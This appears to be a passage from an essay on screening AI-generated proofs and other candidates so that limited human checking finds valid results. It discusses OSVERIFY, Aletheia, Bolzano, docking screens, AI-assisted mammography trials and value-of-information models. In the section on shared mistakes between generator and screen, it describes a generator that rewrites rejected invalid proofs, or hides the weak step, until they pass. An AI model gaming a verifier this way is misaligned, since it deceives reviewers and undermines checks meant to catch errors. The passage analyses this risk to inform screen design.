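Using the highest score raises the risk of rejecting valid proofs. If the validator wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, and the proposer raises ten about a valid proof, that proof has nearly a 10% chance of rejection (own arithmetic). A more thorough proposer therefore needs a more reliable validator. Nie and colleagues put their extra training into the validator, using 1,687 suspected errors that they had labelled with the help of reference answers.

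Some evidence supports the initial guess. On research-level problems, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an AUC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual suspected errors. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the model was ranking different things and the correct answers for the second came from another AI model rather than a person.

### How much reading it saves

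Nie and colleagues tested OSVERIFY on three sets of mathematical solutions. Putnam100 comes from a North American undergraduate competition, Hard2Verify contains AI-written answers to competition-level problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains attempts at 20 research problems. They hid the reference solutions from the screen. They also ran it on fairly weak models, to imitate cases where a problem is too hard for the checker to solve.

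The simplest baseline asked a model once whether a solution was valid. With gpt-oss-120b, this met a 5% cap on false rejections only on Hard2Verify. A stronger baseline, *voting*, asked the same question 16 times and rejected the solution if enough answers were negative. The table gives the share of invalid solutions each method rejected under the 5% cap. The number in brackets is how many checks people would need to do per valid candidate kept if 1% of candidates were valid (own arithmetic).

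| Benchmark | Valid and invalid solutions | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 and 58 | 38% (65) | 70% (32) | 90% (12) |
| Hard2Verify | 37 and 163 | 69% (33) | 85% (17) | 83% (19) |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 and 59 | 36% (68) | 58% (45) | 62% (40) |

Averaged over the three sets, OSVERIFY left people 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, and the trained validator raised the reduction to 57%. With a different model, gpt-5-mini, the average reduction without training was smaller, about 35% (own arithmetic), partly because voting already did well on Hard2Verify.

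These savings are worthwhile, but they still leave too much to check when the pool is large. A screen that performed as the trained validator did on research problems would pass about 3,800 of the 10,000 proofs. At 100 checks a month, reading them would take more than three years. An institution in this position would have to use the scores to rank the proofs as well as to reject some.

Meeting the 5% cap on false rejections in this test does not show that the true rate is below 5%. With 35 valid solutions, the cap allows one false rejection, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they tested on, which inflates the measured performance of both methods. The comparison with voting is still fair, since voting had the same advantage.

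They did run one smaller test, with thresholds set on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because some of the valid solutions had received 16 negative votes out of 16, so any threshold that rejected anything would have rejected them too.

### The shortage of valid examples

Most people looking for rare discoveries don't have 100 valid examples for setting a threshold. To show with 90% confidence that a screen loses at most 5% of valid proofs, they need at least 45 known valid proofs, and the screen must pass every one. If 1% of candidates are valid, finding 45 would take about 4,500 random checks (own arithmetic).

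Borrowing valid proofs from textbooks or old competitions takes much less work, but a screen may treat them differently from new AI-written ones. Putnam100 could have this problem because its valid solutions are the official ones from the competition's archive, while AI models wrote its invalid ones. A validator trained on similar material might partly learn to tell the two styles apart. Training did help most on Putnam100, and it didn't help on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote everything. Nie and colleagues instead explain the Hard2Verify result by saying that the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the errors that the proposer found.

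Some of the examples may not be valid. When Nie and colleagues rechecked Hard2Verify, they concluded that five of the 42 solutions that expert annotators had marked valid were invalid. Under the old labels, a screen that correctly rejected all five would have appeared to lose 12% of the valid solutions.

Chemists can avoid the shortage of labelled examples when a program only has to predict another program's output. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes a filter that learns from a million docked molecules which others are likely to score well. It uses *conformal prediction*, which sets a cut-off from labelled examples to keep the error rate under a chosen limit. Labels are plentiful because the docking program supplies them. But because the labels come from docking, the limit only covers molecules with good docking scores, and if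 docking underrates a useful molecule, the filter will tend to discard it.

The ChemSTEP shortcut allows a slightly more demanding test. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* reports that when the shortcut had recovered an estimated 80% of the top-scoring molecules in the library, it had also recovered 187 of the 241 molecules (78%) that chemists had gone on to synthesise. It therefore missed the synthesised molecules at only a slightly higher rate than top-scoring molecules overall.

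### Why more votes stop helping

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to spend more computing power on a screen, but extra votes soon stop helping. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes per solution from 16 to 64, using gpt-oss-120b and a 5% cap, the share of invalid solutions rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval.

Each vote is another sample of the same model's verdict on the same text. Suppose the model rejects a certain valid proof 70% of the time and a certain invalid proof 60% of the time. More votes measure these rates more precisely, which makes it more likely that the invalid proof will rank above the valid one.

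Changing the rule for counting votes doesn't help much. If one negative vote out of 16 is enough to reject a proof, a valid proof with a 10% chance of a negative vote each time has an 81% chance of being rejected (own arithmetic). This rule broke the 5% cap on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. Requiring all 16 votes to be negative protected valid solutions better, but with gpt-oss-120b it caught only about 20% of the invalid ones on Putnam100.

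OSVERIFY also levels off, but at a higher point. Dividing solutions into smaller parts helped little after the second split. With the same amount of computing, asking a narrower question worked better than repeating the broad one. At about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for each Putnam solution, voting rejected 41% of the invalid solutions, OSVERIFY 86%, and OSVERIFY with the trained validator 95%.

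### What counts as a serious error

The validator's threshold depends partly on how its instructions define a serious error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much this wording matters in an audit of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Their method also has one stage that proposes errors and another that tries to refute them. Searches of 565 notes produced 13,678 possible errors, and a filter for importance reduced these to 5,898. Two AI models were then instructed to refute any that they defensibly could, which left 618.

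Fox and colleagues then reviewed 1,295 of the possible errors again, changing only the instruction. The reviewing model upheld 9.3% of them under the strict wording and 79.0% under a lenient one. Two clinicians also judged separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts. They considered 32 of the 33 upheld errors genuine, but also all 13 of the refuted ones. Those 13 came from errors that the models had rated as important but still refuted, so they aren't representative of everything refuted. Still, a strict validator's confirmations seem to deserve more trust than its dismissals. In a screen for proofs, strict wording for upholding errors would reject fewer valid candidates but let more bad ones through. A false-rejection rate measured with one prompt also need not hold for another.

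The same question of severity applies to OSVERIFY's most striking result. Running on leading commercial models, OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. However, the main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after corrections.

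This is good evidence that the method can find real errors in research papers, although Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised. It also shows why automatic rejection is risky. If a valid paper is one whose main result is true, a screen that rejected all 11 for their mistakes would have a false-rejection rate of 100%. When a confirmed error looks repairable, returning the paper for correction would be more sensible than discarding it.

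### What mathematicians found behind the screens

Open problems don't have known answers as benchmarks do, so only human readers can establish what a screen has passed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports one of the most complete counts of this kind. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems the database then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that judges proofs in ordinary language.

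| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier left as potentially correct | 212 |
| Candidates that a quick human review left for domain experts | 27 |
| Answers that people graded as ambiguous | 12 |
| Answers that people graded as fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Answers that were technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
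| Answers that also seemed to be new | 4 |

The last five rows don't come strictly after the 27. Since 63 answers were technically correct, the quick review must have set aside more than half of them, presumably because they solved the wrong problem. Most of the quick reviewers weren't experts in the relevant fields, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they may have accepted noisier judgments to save time.

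Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, but the verifier still passed them. Some problem statements contained mistakes that made the problems too easy. More often, a term had several accepted meanings, and Aletheia didn't have the definitions given on Bloom's site. A formal proof checker would not have solved this problem either because, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research*, their survey of AI mathematics, it can't establish that a formal statement is the intended one.

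Checking novelty and intent took the team longer than checking the proofs. Nine of the 13 good answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had located five of those solutions itself and had apparently rediscovered the other four. As many as nine answers once seemed new, but that number fell to four as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions. Counting checks per valid candidate therefore understates the work, because the candidates that survive longest also take the most time.

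Even the experts' verdicts were somewhat noisy. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues consider the most interesting of the four new results. Four accepted the answer, and one rejected it because it called an important step "standard" without proving that step. They couldn't resolve the disagreement through discussion, and the paper presents the answer from another run instead.

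The 1.9% figure (13 of 700) doesn't measure how often AI can solve open problems, because nine of the 13 problems weren't really open. Feng and colleagues think the other four had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The figure also comes from a single agent in late 2025. AI systems have since contributed to harder problems, including a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture that mathematicians checked and refined.

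The 13 good answers among the 200 with a definite grade give a hit rate of 6.5%, or about 15 checks for each good answer. This rate doesn't measure how many good answers the verifier rejected. The team didn't have enough people to evaluate all 700 outputs, so it relied on the verifier to exclude 488 of them. If 13 of those 488, less than 3%, were also good, the false-rejection rate would be 50% (own arithmetic). Estimating the actual rate would require checking a sample of the rejected answers.

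The project behind Bolzano, an open-source system from Charles University in Prague, reached a similar point, but it began with successes and then added volume. In Bolzano, AI provers work on a problem in rounds. After each one, an AI verifier criticises their work and decides what goes into a shared set of notes. Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, present eight results, and domain experts verified all the proofs. They classify six as publishable research and five as essentially autonomous. Human advice mattered in some of the others. In one complexity theory case, the first proof had flaws, and Bolzano produced a nearly complete one only after an expert told it to abandon its case analysis. Because these eight cases were selected, they show that the system can produce sound results but not how often it does.

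*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026), a later report with the same main title, describes running the system on about 3,800 open problems that AI agents had extracted from research papers. Screening left 485 promising outputs, and the report counts 214 problems as solved. Most of that total is an estimate based partly on language models' judgments, although feedback from many of the original papers' authors suggested that it was reasonable.

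The most reliable figures come from the 420 problems in papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Bolzano flagged 41 promising outputs, and the team counts only the four that it checked carefully and that the papers' authors confirmed. In two of those cases, the authors reviewed only the main idea, not the full proof. For the other three collections, the team estimates that 210 of 444 promising outputs solved their problems, or 47%, compared with 10% for STOC. Those estimates could still be accurate, because the problems differed and some of the 37 unconfirmed STOC outputs may be right. But the total of 214 solved problems rests mainly on screening, since only four were confirmed.

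People who examined the outputs found missing assumptions, proofs of weaker statements than the original question asked for, invalid arguments and results that others had already published. Nobody systematically reviewed the roughly 3,300 unflagged outputs, and Zámečník and colleagues say that some of these may contain solutions.

### Larger pools and the screen's rare mistakes

A screen can have a rare weakness that does little harm in a small pool but ruins the results in a large one. Suppose that one invalid proof in 1,000 has a feature that the screen overrates so much that the proof scores above all proofs without it. In the pool of 10,000, such proofs take up about ten of the 100 checks. With an AUC of about 0.90, the number of valid proofs found falls from 27 to about 26. In a pool of 100,000, such proofs take up 99 checks, and the number of valid proofs found falls from 61 to at most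 one (own arithmetic). The AUC is almost the same in both pools, so it would not reveal the weakness.

Docking scores are known to favor larger molecules. In *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* (2026), a computational study, molecules with more heavy atoms tended to get better scores at every target. The same few large drugs ranked at the top for unrelated targets, while trimethoprim and novobiocin, two antibiotics known to work, ranked in the middle. The study points out that this bias usually goes unnoticed because nobody looks up the scores of drugs that didn't make the list. Adding some known valid cases to the pool and checking their ranks is an easy way to uncover it.

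Laboratory tests of very large libraries are more encouraging. According to *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*, Lyu, Shoichet, Irwin and colleagues had 549 molecules from their docked library made and tested for the dopamine receptor and 44 for a bacterial enzyme, and both searches led to best-in-class molecules. For the dopamine receptor, *G protein-coupled receptors* reports that 30 molecules, about one in 18 of those tested, were active at concentrations below one micromolar. From how hit rates changed with score, the chemists estimated that about one molecule in 873 would bind that strongly. Docking therefore made strong binders nearly 50 times as common among the tested molecules (own arithmetic).

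The trend seems to continue in larger libraries. Rachman and colleagues docked libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against a cannabis receptor, and the larger one had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules. Hit rates rose with the score, whereas they should have dropped at the top ranks if artifacts had taken over there. In the best range of scores, the larger library also had the higher hit rate, but this comparison is weak because so few molecules from the smaller library were tested.

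Choosing by eye also let the chemists skip molecules with an implausible fit, so the results don't show what the top-ranked molecules would have yielded without this selection. An institution that sends the highest-scoring proofs straight to its checkers lacks this safeguard. It would probably benefit from having someone first skim the top few hundred for suspicious similarities.

### When generator and screen make the same mistakes

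When a screen shares the generator's blind spots, running it again soon stops helping. Suppose that 500 of the 9,900 invalid proofs contain an error that the model can't detect, and that each pass by the model catches 90% of the others. One pass leaves 1,440 invalid proofs, a second leaves 594 and a third leaves 509. Further passes can't bring the number below 500, but one pass by a different screen that catches half of those 500 would remove 250 (own arithmetic).

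Aletheia gave 50 technically correct answers to unintended readings of Erdős problems, apparently because it lacked the definitions used on the problems' website. Its verifier presumably lacked them too, so it couldn't catch the misreadings. Repeating the verification would not have helped, but adding the definitions to the prompt might have.

Shared errors can also accumulate. In Bolzano, only the verifier can write to the shared notes, and every later round starts from them. Zámečník and colleagues warn that if the verifier accepts a false lemma, later agents may repeat it with increasing confidence. Apparent agreement between several agents could then result from a single mistake.

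The natural remedy is to use a model from another developer. Bolzano lets its users choose a different model for each prover. Balko and colleagues mention reports that mixing models counteracts *self-preference bias*, a model's tendency to favour its own output, but they don't test this. The scribe audit suggests that a second model may add less than people hope. One reviewing model alone flagged 27.8% of a sample of notes, and another flagged 54.8%. Adding the second model's opinion to the first's, with a third model to break ties, raised the 27.8% figure by only one percentage point.

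Changing the task may help more than changing the model. The same model did better when it judged single errors instead of whole solutions. OSVERIFY also found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed in an earlier version of a number theory paper on the Manin constant. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that models miss some errors because of how people pose the question rather than because of the model itself.

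In chemistry, a screen is independent of the generator only if the two use different information. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends docking as a separate filter for molecules whose generator used known drugs or some other predictor, and cautions that a docking score is not a measurement of binding. If the generator was trained to produce good docking scores, docking its molecules again would mostly confirm that the training worked.

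A generator can get invalid proofs past a screen without any training, simply by rewriting and resubmitting them. Suppose 1% of proofs are valid, and a screen rejects 95% of invalid proofs and 5% of valid ones. People then need about six checks per valid proof kept. If the generator may rewrite each rejected proof until it has made 20 attempts, and each attempt at an invalid proof has an independent 5% chance of passing, 64% of the invalid proofs will eventually pass, and people will need about 65 checks per valid proof (own arithmetic). Real attempts aren't independent, and some rewrites fix the error, so the increase will often be smaller. But it can also be larger if the generator is given the reasons for a rejection, because it can then hide the weak step instead of repairing it.

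Such feedback can also be very useful. Nie and colleagues connected OSVERIFY to an automated problem solver and let it reject failed attempts as the solver worked. The combined system proved three open statements related to the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that link number theory to other parts of mathematics, and human experts confirmed the proofs. Their check was important because passing a screen that has guided the work is weaker evidence than passing one the generator has never encountered. To get both the feedback and the stronger evidence, an institution can give the generator one screen to work against and keep a different one for the final selection, as long as the second screen's results never reach the generator.

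## Deciding which records are worth a human check

A check is useful only if its result could change what somebody does with the proof. Checking the highest-scoring proofs finds the most valid ones, but it isn't always the best use of 100 checks. If an institution would accept a proof without a check, and would almost certainly be right to, having a mathematician spend three days confirming it changes very little.

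The decision analyst Ronald Howard stated this principle in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty from probabilities alone, and Howard objected that how much an uncertainty matters also depends on what it affects. He proposed valuing information by how much it raises the expected payoff of a decision. In his example, a firm bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much to the firm as learning its own costs, because the firm can then bid just below its rival.

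### The value of a perfect check

Suppose a record is valid with probability q. Accepting it gains V if it is valid and loses L if it isn't, while rejecting it has a payoff of zero. Without a check, the expected payoff of accepting is qV − (1 − q)L. This is positive when q is above L ÷ (V + L), so the institution should accept the record above that point and reject it below.

A perfect check lets the institution accept the record only if it is valid. If the institution would otherwise have rejected the record, the check rescues something worth V with probability q. If it would otherwise have accepted the record, the check prevents a loss of L with probability 1 − q. An institution that chooses the better default is always left with the smaller of these two expected losses, so

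value of a check = min(qV, (1 − q)L) − cost of the check.

The table sets V at 100 and L at 25 and leaves out the cost of checking.

| Probability of being valid (q) | Best action without a check | Payoff without a check | Payoff with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Reject | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | Either | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.90 | Accept | 87.5 | 90 | 2.5 |

The value of a check rises until q = L ÷ (V + L), which is 0.2 here, then falls to zero as q approaches 1. Checking a record with a 20% chance of being valid is worth eight times as much as checking one with a 90% chance.

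The peak's location depends only on the ratio of L to V, so an institution can estimate that ratio even if it can't put a figure on either one. The peak is at the lowest probability at which the institution would accept a record unchecked. If a false theorem does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the peak moves to 0.9, and the best record to check is one with a 90% chance of being true.

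The same reasoning can show that a fallible check is worthless. Suppose a checker never passes an invalid record but rejects 5% of valid ones. With the stakes in the table, a record with q = 0.9 that fails this check still has a 31% chance of being valid (own arithmetic). Since 31% is above 20%, the institution should accept the record whatever the checker concludes.

### When the highest scores deserve the checks

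If nearly every record falls below the peak, the value of a check rises with q for nearly all of them, and the rule from You's model of checking the B highest scores gives nearly the same result as the best plan. The running example with an AUC of 0.90 comes close to this case, since only about 56 of the 10,000 proofs have a probability above 0.2. The best plan would accept the nine proofs most likely to be correct without checking them and check the next 100, for a total payoff of about 2,710. Checking the top 100 and rejecting the rest gives about 2,660 (own arithmetic), and few institutions would accept unread proofs to gain the extra 2%.

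In a pool of 100,000, the two rules select different proofs. About 560 proofs now have a probability of being correct above 0.2, and the top 100 are all above 0.46. If the institution accepts everything above 0.2 by default, checking the top 100 prevents about 39 bad acceptances, worth about 970. Checking the 100 proofs closest to 0.2 is worth nearly 2,000 (own arithmetic).

This comparison holds only if the institution would accept a proof with a one-in-five chance of being right, which most mathematicians would not. If an institution rejects every unchecked record, a check is worth qV at any probability, and the records with the highest scores should be checked first. In the larger pool, checking the top 100 would then yield about 6,100, and checking the 100 near the peak only about 2,100. If the institution accepts every unchecked record, as many do with code changes, a check is worth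 (1 − q)L, and the most suspicious records should be checked first. The choice of which records to check therefore depends on what happens to the unchecked ones.

Checking near the peak also requires the screen to give accurate probabilities, while checking the top scores requires only the right order. Those probabilities change with prevalence. If the share of valid proofs fell from 1% to 0.1% and nobody adjusted the scores, a proof labelled 0.2 would have about a 0.024 probability of being valid (own arithmetic). Where the probabilities are doubtful and the default is rejection, checking the top scores seems safer.

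### Checks that take different amounts of work

When reviewers have a fixed number of hours rather than a fixed number of checks, the natural ranking is by value per hour. Ten one-hour checks worth 5 each are a much better use of ten hours than a single ten-hour check worth 20, because they return 5 per hour instead of 2.

This ranking can go wrong when single checks take a large part of the budget. Suppose ten hours remain. One check takes six hours and is worth 18, while two others each take five hours and are worth 14. The six-hour check has the highest value per hour, but doing it first leaves too little time for either of the others, so the institution gets 18 instead of the 28 it would get from the two five-hour checks.

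The time a check takes can also depend on its result. A reader who finds a fatal error on page 3 can stop there, whereas confirming a proof means reading all of it. If confirming takes ten hours and refuting takes two on average, a proof with q = 0.2 needs 3.6 hours on average and one with q = 0.9 needs 9.2. With V at 100 and L at 25, the value per hour is 5.6 for the proof at 0.2 and 0.27 for the one at 0.9. A proof at 0.01 has a value of 0.48 per hour, so it ranks above the proof at 0.9, although it ranked lower in the table (own arithmetic).

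An institution that can hire more checkers must instead decide when to stop paying for checks. A check that costs c is worthwhile when q lies between c ÷ V and 1 − c ÷ L. With the stakes above and a cost of 5, any record with q between 5% and 80% is worth checking. If a check cost more than 20, no record would be worth checking.

### Searching for a single best item

Sometimes only the best result is useful. A company that needs one supplier, or one molecule to develop, gains little from a second good one. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the order in which to examine candidates when each examination takes time or money and the searcher can keep only one candidate.

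Weitzman's rule gives each candidate a *reservation value*, z. This is the guaranteed payoff that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping and examining the candidate. If X is the candidate's unknown worth and c the cost of examining it, z solves

expected value of max(X − z, 0) = c.

The searcher examines candidates in descending order of z and stops once the best one found is worth more than the z of every remaining candidate. For a candidate that is worth v with probability q and nothing otherwise, z is v − c ÷ q.

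Suppose molecule A has a 90% chance of being worth 60, molecule B has a 40% chance of being worth 120, and testing either costs 20. Tested alone, A has the higher expected profit, 34 against 28, and is far more likely to succeed. But A's reservation value is about 38 and B's is 70, so the company should test B first. If B succeeds, the company stops and saves the cost of testing A. If it started with A and A succeeded, B would still be worth testing, because B's reservation value of 70 is higher than the 60 already in hand. Starting with B gives an expected profit of 48.4, compared with 40.4 for starting with A (own arithmetic).

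The rule therefore favours candidates that are unlikely to succeed but could be very valuable over safe candidates with modest potential. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes that candidates are independent, that the searcher examines them one at a time and can go back to an earlier one, and that nobody can use a candidate without examining it. Laboratories often test molecules in batches, which breaks the assumption that candidates are examined one at a time.

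### Mammograms with one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a large randomised test of using AI to decide how much human attention each breast cancer screening examination gets. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 or that the software failed to score.

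The AI system did more than assign readers. As Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe, the radiologists could see the risk score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them. Their instructions were to call back every woman in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. (Radiologists name this a "recall", which has nothing to do with recall as the share of target cases found.)

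Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read. The table combines the 2025 results with the two-year follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). *Interval cancers* are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

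| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

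Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms was almost the same. Of the women they called back, 30.5% had cancer, compared with 25.5% in the standard group.

The result for interval cancers is less clear than much of the publicity suggested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented it as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial was meant to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues offer these figures only as description.

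### Why the second readings were worth so little

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, breaks down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group by risk score. The breakdown shows how the radiologists could skip so many readings.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
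|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading helps only if the first reader made a mistake, and a mistake is very unlikely to matter where one woman in 5,000 has a detectable cancer. Lång and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 in a group the size of MASAI's. Only 15% of the cancers in the table had scores below 10. If second readers help in proportion to the cancers present, dropping the second reading for women with those scores would have missed three or four cancers and saved about 48,000 readings (own arithmetic). The number missed could be a little higher, because single readers may have overlooked some low-scoring cancers, which would make the 15% too low.

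The riskiest 1%, where q is high, contained 490 women. Radiologists called back 189 of them and found cancer in 136. At least 28% of the 490 therefore had cancer, about the same share as among all the women called back in the AI group. Calling back all 490 without reading their images would have found cancer about as often as an ordinary callback does. Reading the images still spared 301 women a callback, although some of them may have had a cancer that the readers missed.

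Every woman in MASAI's standard group had two readers, and no woman in the AI group had more than two. The AI group had fewer readings overall because the trial cut the human effort spent on low-risk examinations. Fewer readings can't by themselves uncover more cancers, so the 76 extra cancers must have come from something else, such as the marks on the images, the visible scores, the instruction to call back the riskiest women or closer attention to a shorter list. The trial tested all of these together and can't separate their effects. Detection was 20% higher in the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to work with the AI, which would fit an effect of the reading support better than an effect of the triage.

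The benefit of finding the extra cancers is also hard to judge. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, but only 11 fewer turned up later as interval cancers. The other 65 were presumably cancers that a later screening would have found, or that might never have caused trouble. Low-grade *in situ* cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase, which is reassuring. Still, finding those 65 raises the share of cancers found at screening, whichever kind they were. If the AI group had had the same total number of cancers as the standard group, its 82 interval cancers would have put that share at 77% instead of 80.5% (own arithmetic).

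At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show that an institution can leave low-risk records unread. It also took place in one country, with one reading centre, one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Its follow-up was too short to measure deaths. The economic analysis was still under way in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce the method.

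### An extra scan for women at high risk

A later Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, did add a check for high-risk records. It used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that an AI tool scored the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal results and rated 4,555 (7.6%) as high risk. Of these, 1,315 took part in a randomised comparison between an offer of MRI and mammography alone.

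The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted late detections, meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 late detections per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. About one late detection was avoided for every 47 women in the MRI group (own arithmetic).

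Among women whom the tool rated as low risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000 without any MRI. Those women were not part of the randomised comparison, but a check can't prevent more late detections than would occur without it, so even a perfect MRI would have to be given to more than 330 of them to prevent one. This illustrates the formula to the left of the peak, where the value of a check can't exceed qV. This result is better evidence than MASAI for giving scarce checks to high-risk records.

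The AI score also seems to have chosen women for supplemental MRI better than the usual alternatives. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *AI-based score as a selection tool for supplemental MRI after negative mammography* describes earlier results in which the score was about four times as efficient at finding cancers as the next-best methods, based on breast density and standard risk models.

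However, the numbers are small. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rates correspond to roughly 17 women in one group and three in the other (own arithmetic). Fewer than a third of the high-risk women took part, and those who did may differ from the rest. Nobody knows yet whether the scans save lives or are worth their cost, and regulators haven't approved the tool for clinical use.

Neither trial solves the problem of cancers that the AI scores too low. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which exams with a Transpara score of 10 included 87–90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Assigning more readers to the exams with top scores would not catch the other 55% of interval cancers, because those exams scored lower.

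### One check that settles many records

The formula so far values each record separately, but one result often bears on several. Suppose 30 AI-written proofs rely on the same lemma, which is true with probability 0.5. Each proof has a 30% chance of being valid if the lemma is true and no chance if it is false, so its overall chance is 15%. With V at 100 and L at 25, the institution would reject all 30. If a mathematician confirms the lemma, each proof's chance rises to 30%, and the institution would accept them all for an expected payoff of 12.5 each. Checking the lemma is therefore worth 0.5 × 30 × 12.5, or about 188 (own arithmetic). With the same V and L, checking a single isolated proof could be worth at most 20.

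Faults can cluster in the same way. In the inspection example, 60 of the 100 faulty code changes come from one false assumption, so a person who finds one of them and traces its cause knows where to look for the other 59. Reviewers who only correct the fault and move on to the next record don't use most of what they have learned.

Some checks can cover several records at once. In *group testing*, which the economist Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for blood samples from army recruits, a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests them individually only if the mixture tests positive. If 1% of 10,000 people are infected and each mixture contains 11 samples, this takes about 1,960 tests instead of 10,000 (own arithmetic). Programmers can similarly run a test suite on a batch of code changes, but there is no obvious way to read several unrelated proofs at once.

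Other people can also reuse the result of a check. *Epistemic Throughput* assumes that everyone can see the outcome of every check, so it can treat the checking budget as belonging to a whole community. If outcomes were private, much of that budget could be wasted on duplicate checks. If two groups of mathematicians rank the same 10,000 proofs with the same screen and each checks the top 100 in private, they find the same 27 valid proofs twice. If they share the work and check the top 200, they find about 37 (own arithmetic).

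The value of a shared check is the sum of its values to everyone who will act on it, and those values can differ a lot between users. Suppose a record has q = 0.5 and V = 100. A user with L = 25 would accept it unchecked and gains 12.5 from a check, while a more cautious user with L = 400 would reject it and gains 50. Because each user counts only their own gain, useful checks may never happen. If a check costs 20 and ten institutions would each gain 5 from it, none has a reason to pay for it alone, although together they would gain 50.

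Old checks can also help to judge a new screen. The MASAI team has stored its mammograms so that researchers can run later AI versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* made a similar comparison using past examinations. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. For interval cancers, the newer version did so for 44.5% and the older one for 45.0%, so the update brought no gain on the cases that readers had missed. An institution can make this comparison without paying for new biopsies. But if it keeps adjusting a screen to the same stored cases, they gradually stop being a fair test.

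### Checks that improve the screen

A check also produces a labelled example, which engineers can use to train the screen. You's theorem doesn't include this benefit. It covers a single round of screening and checking, which You contrasts with *active learning*, where a system uses earlier results to choose what to measure next.

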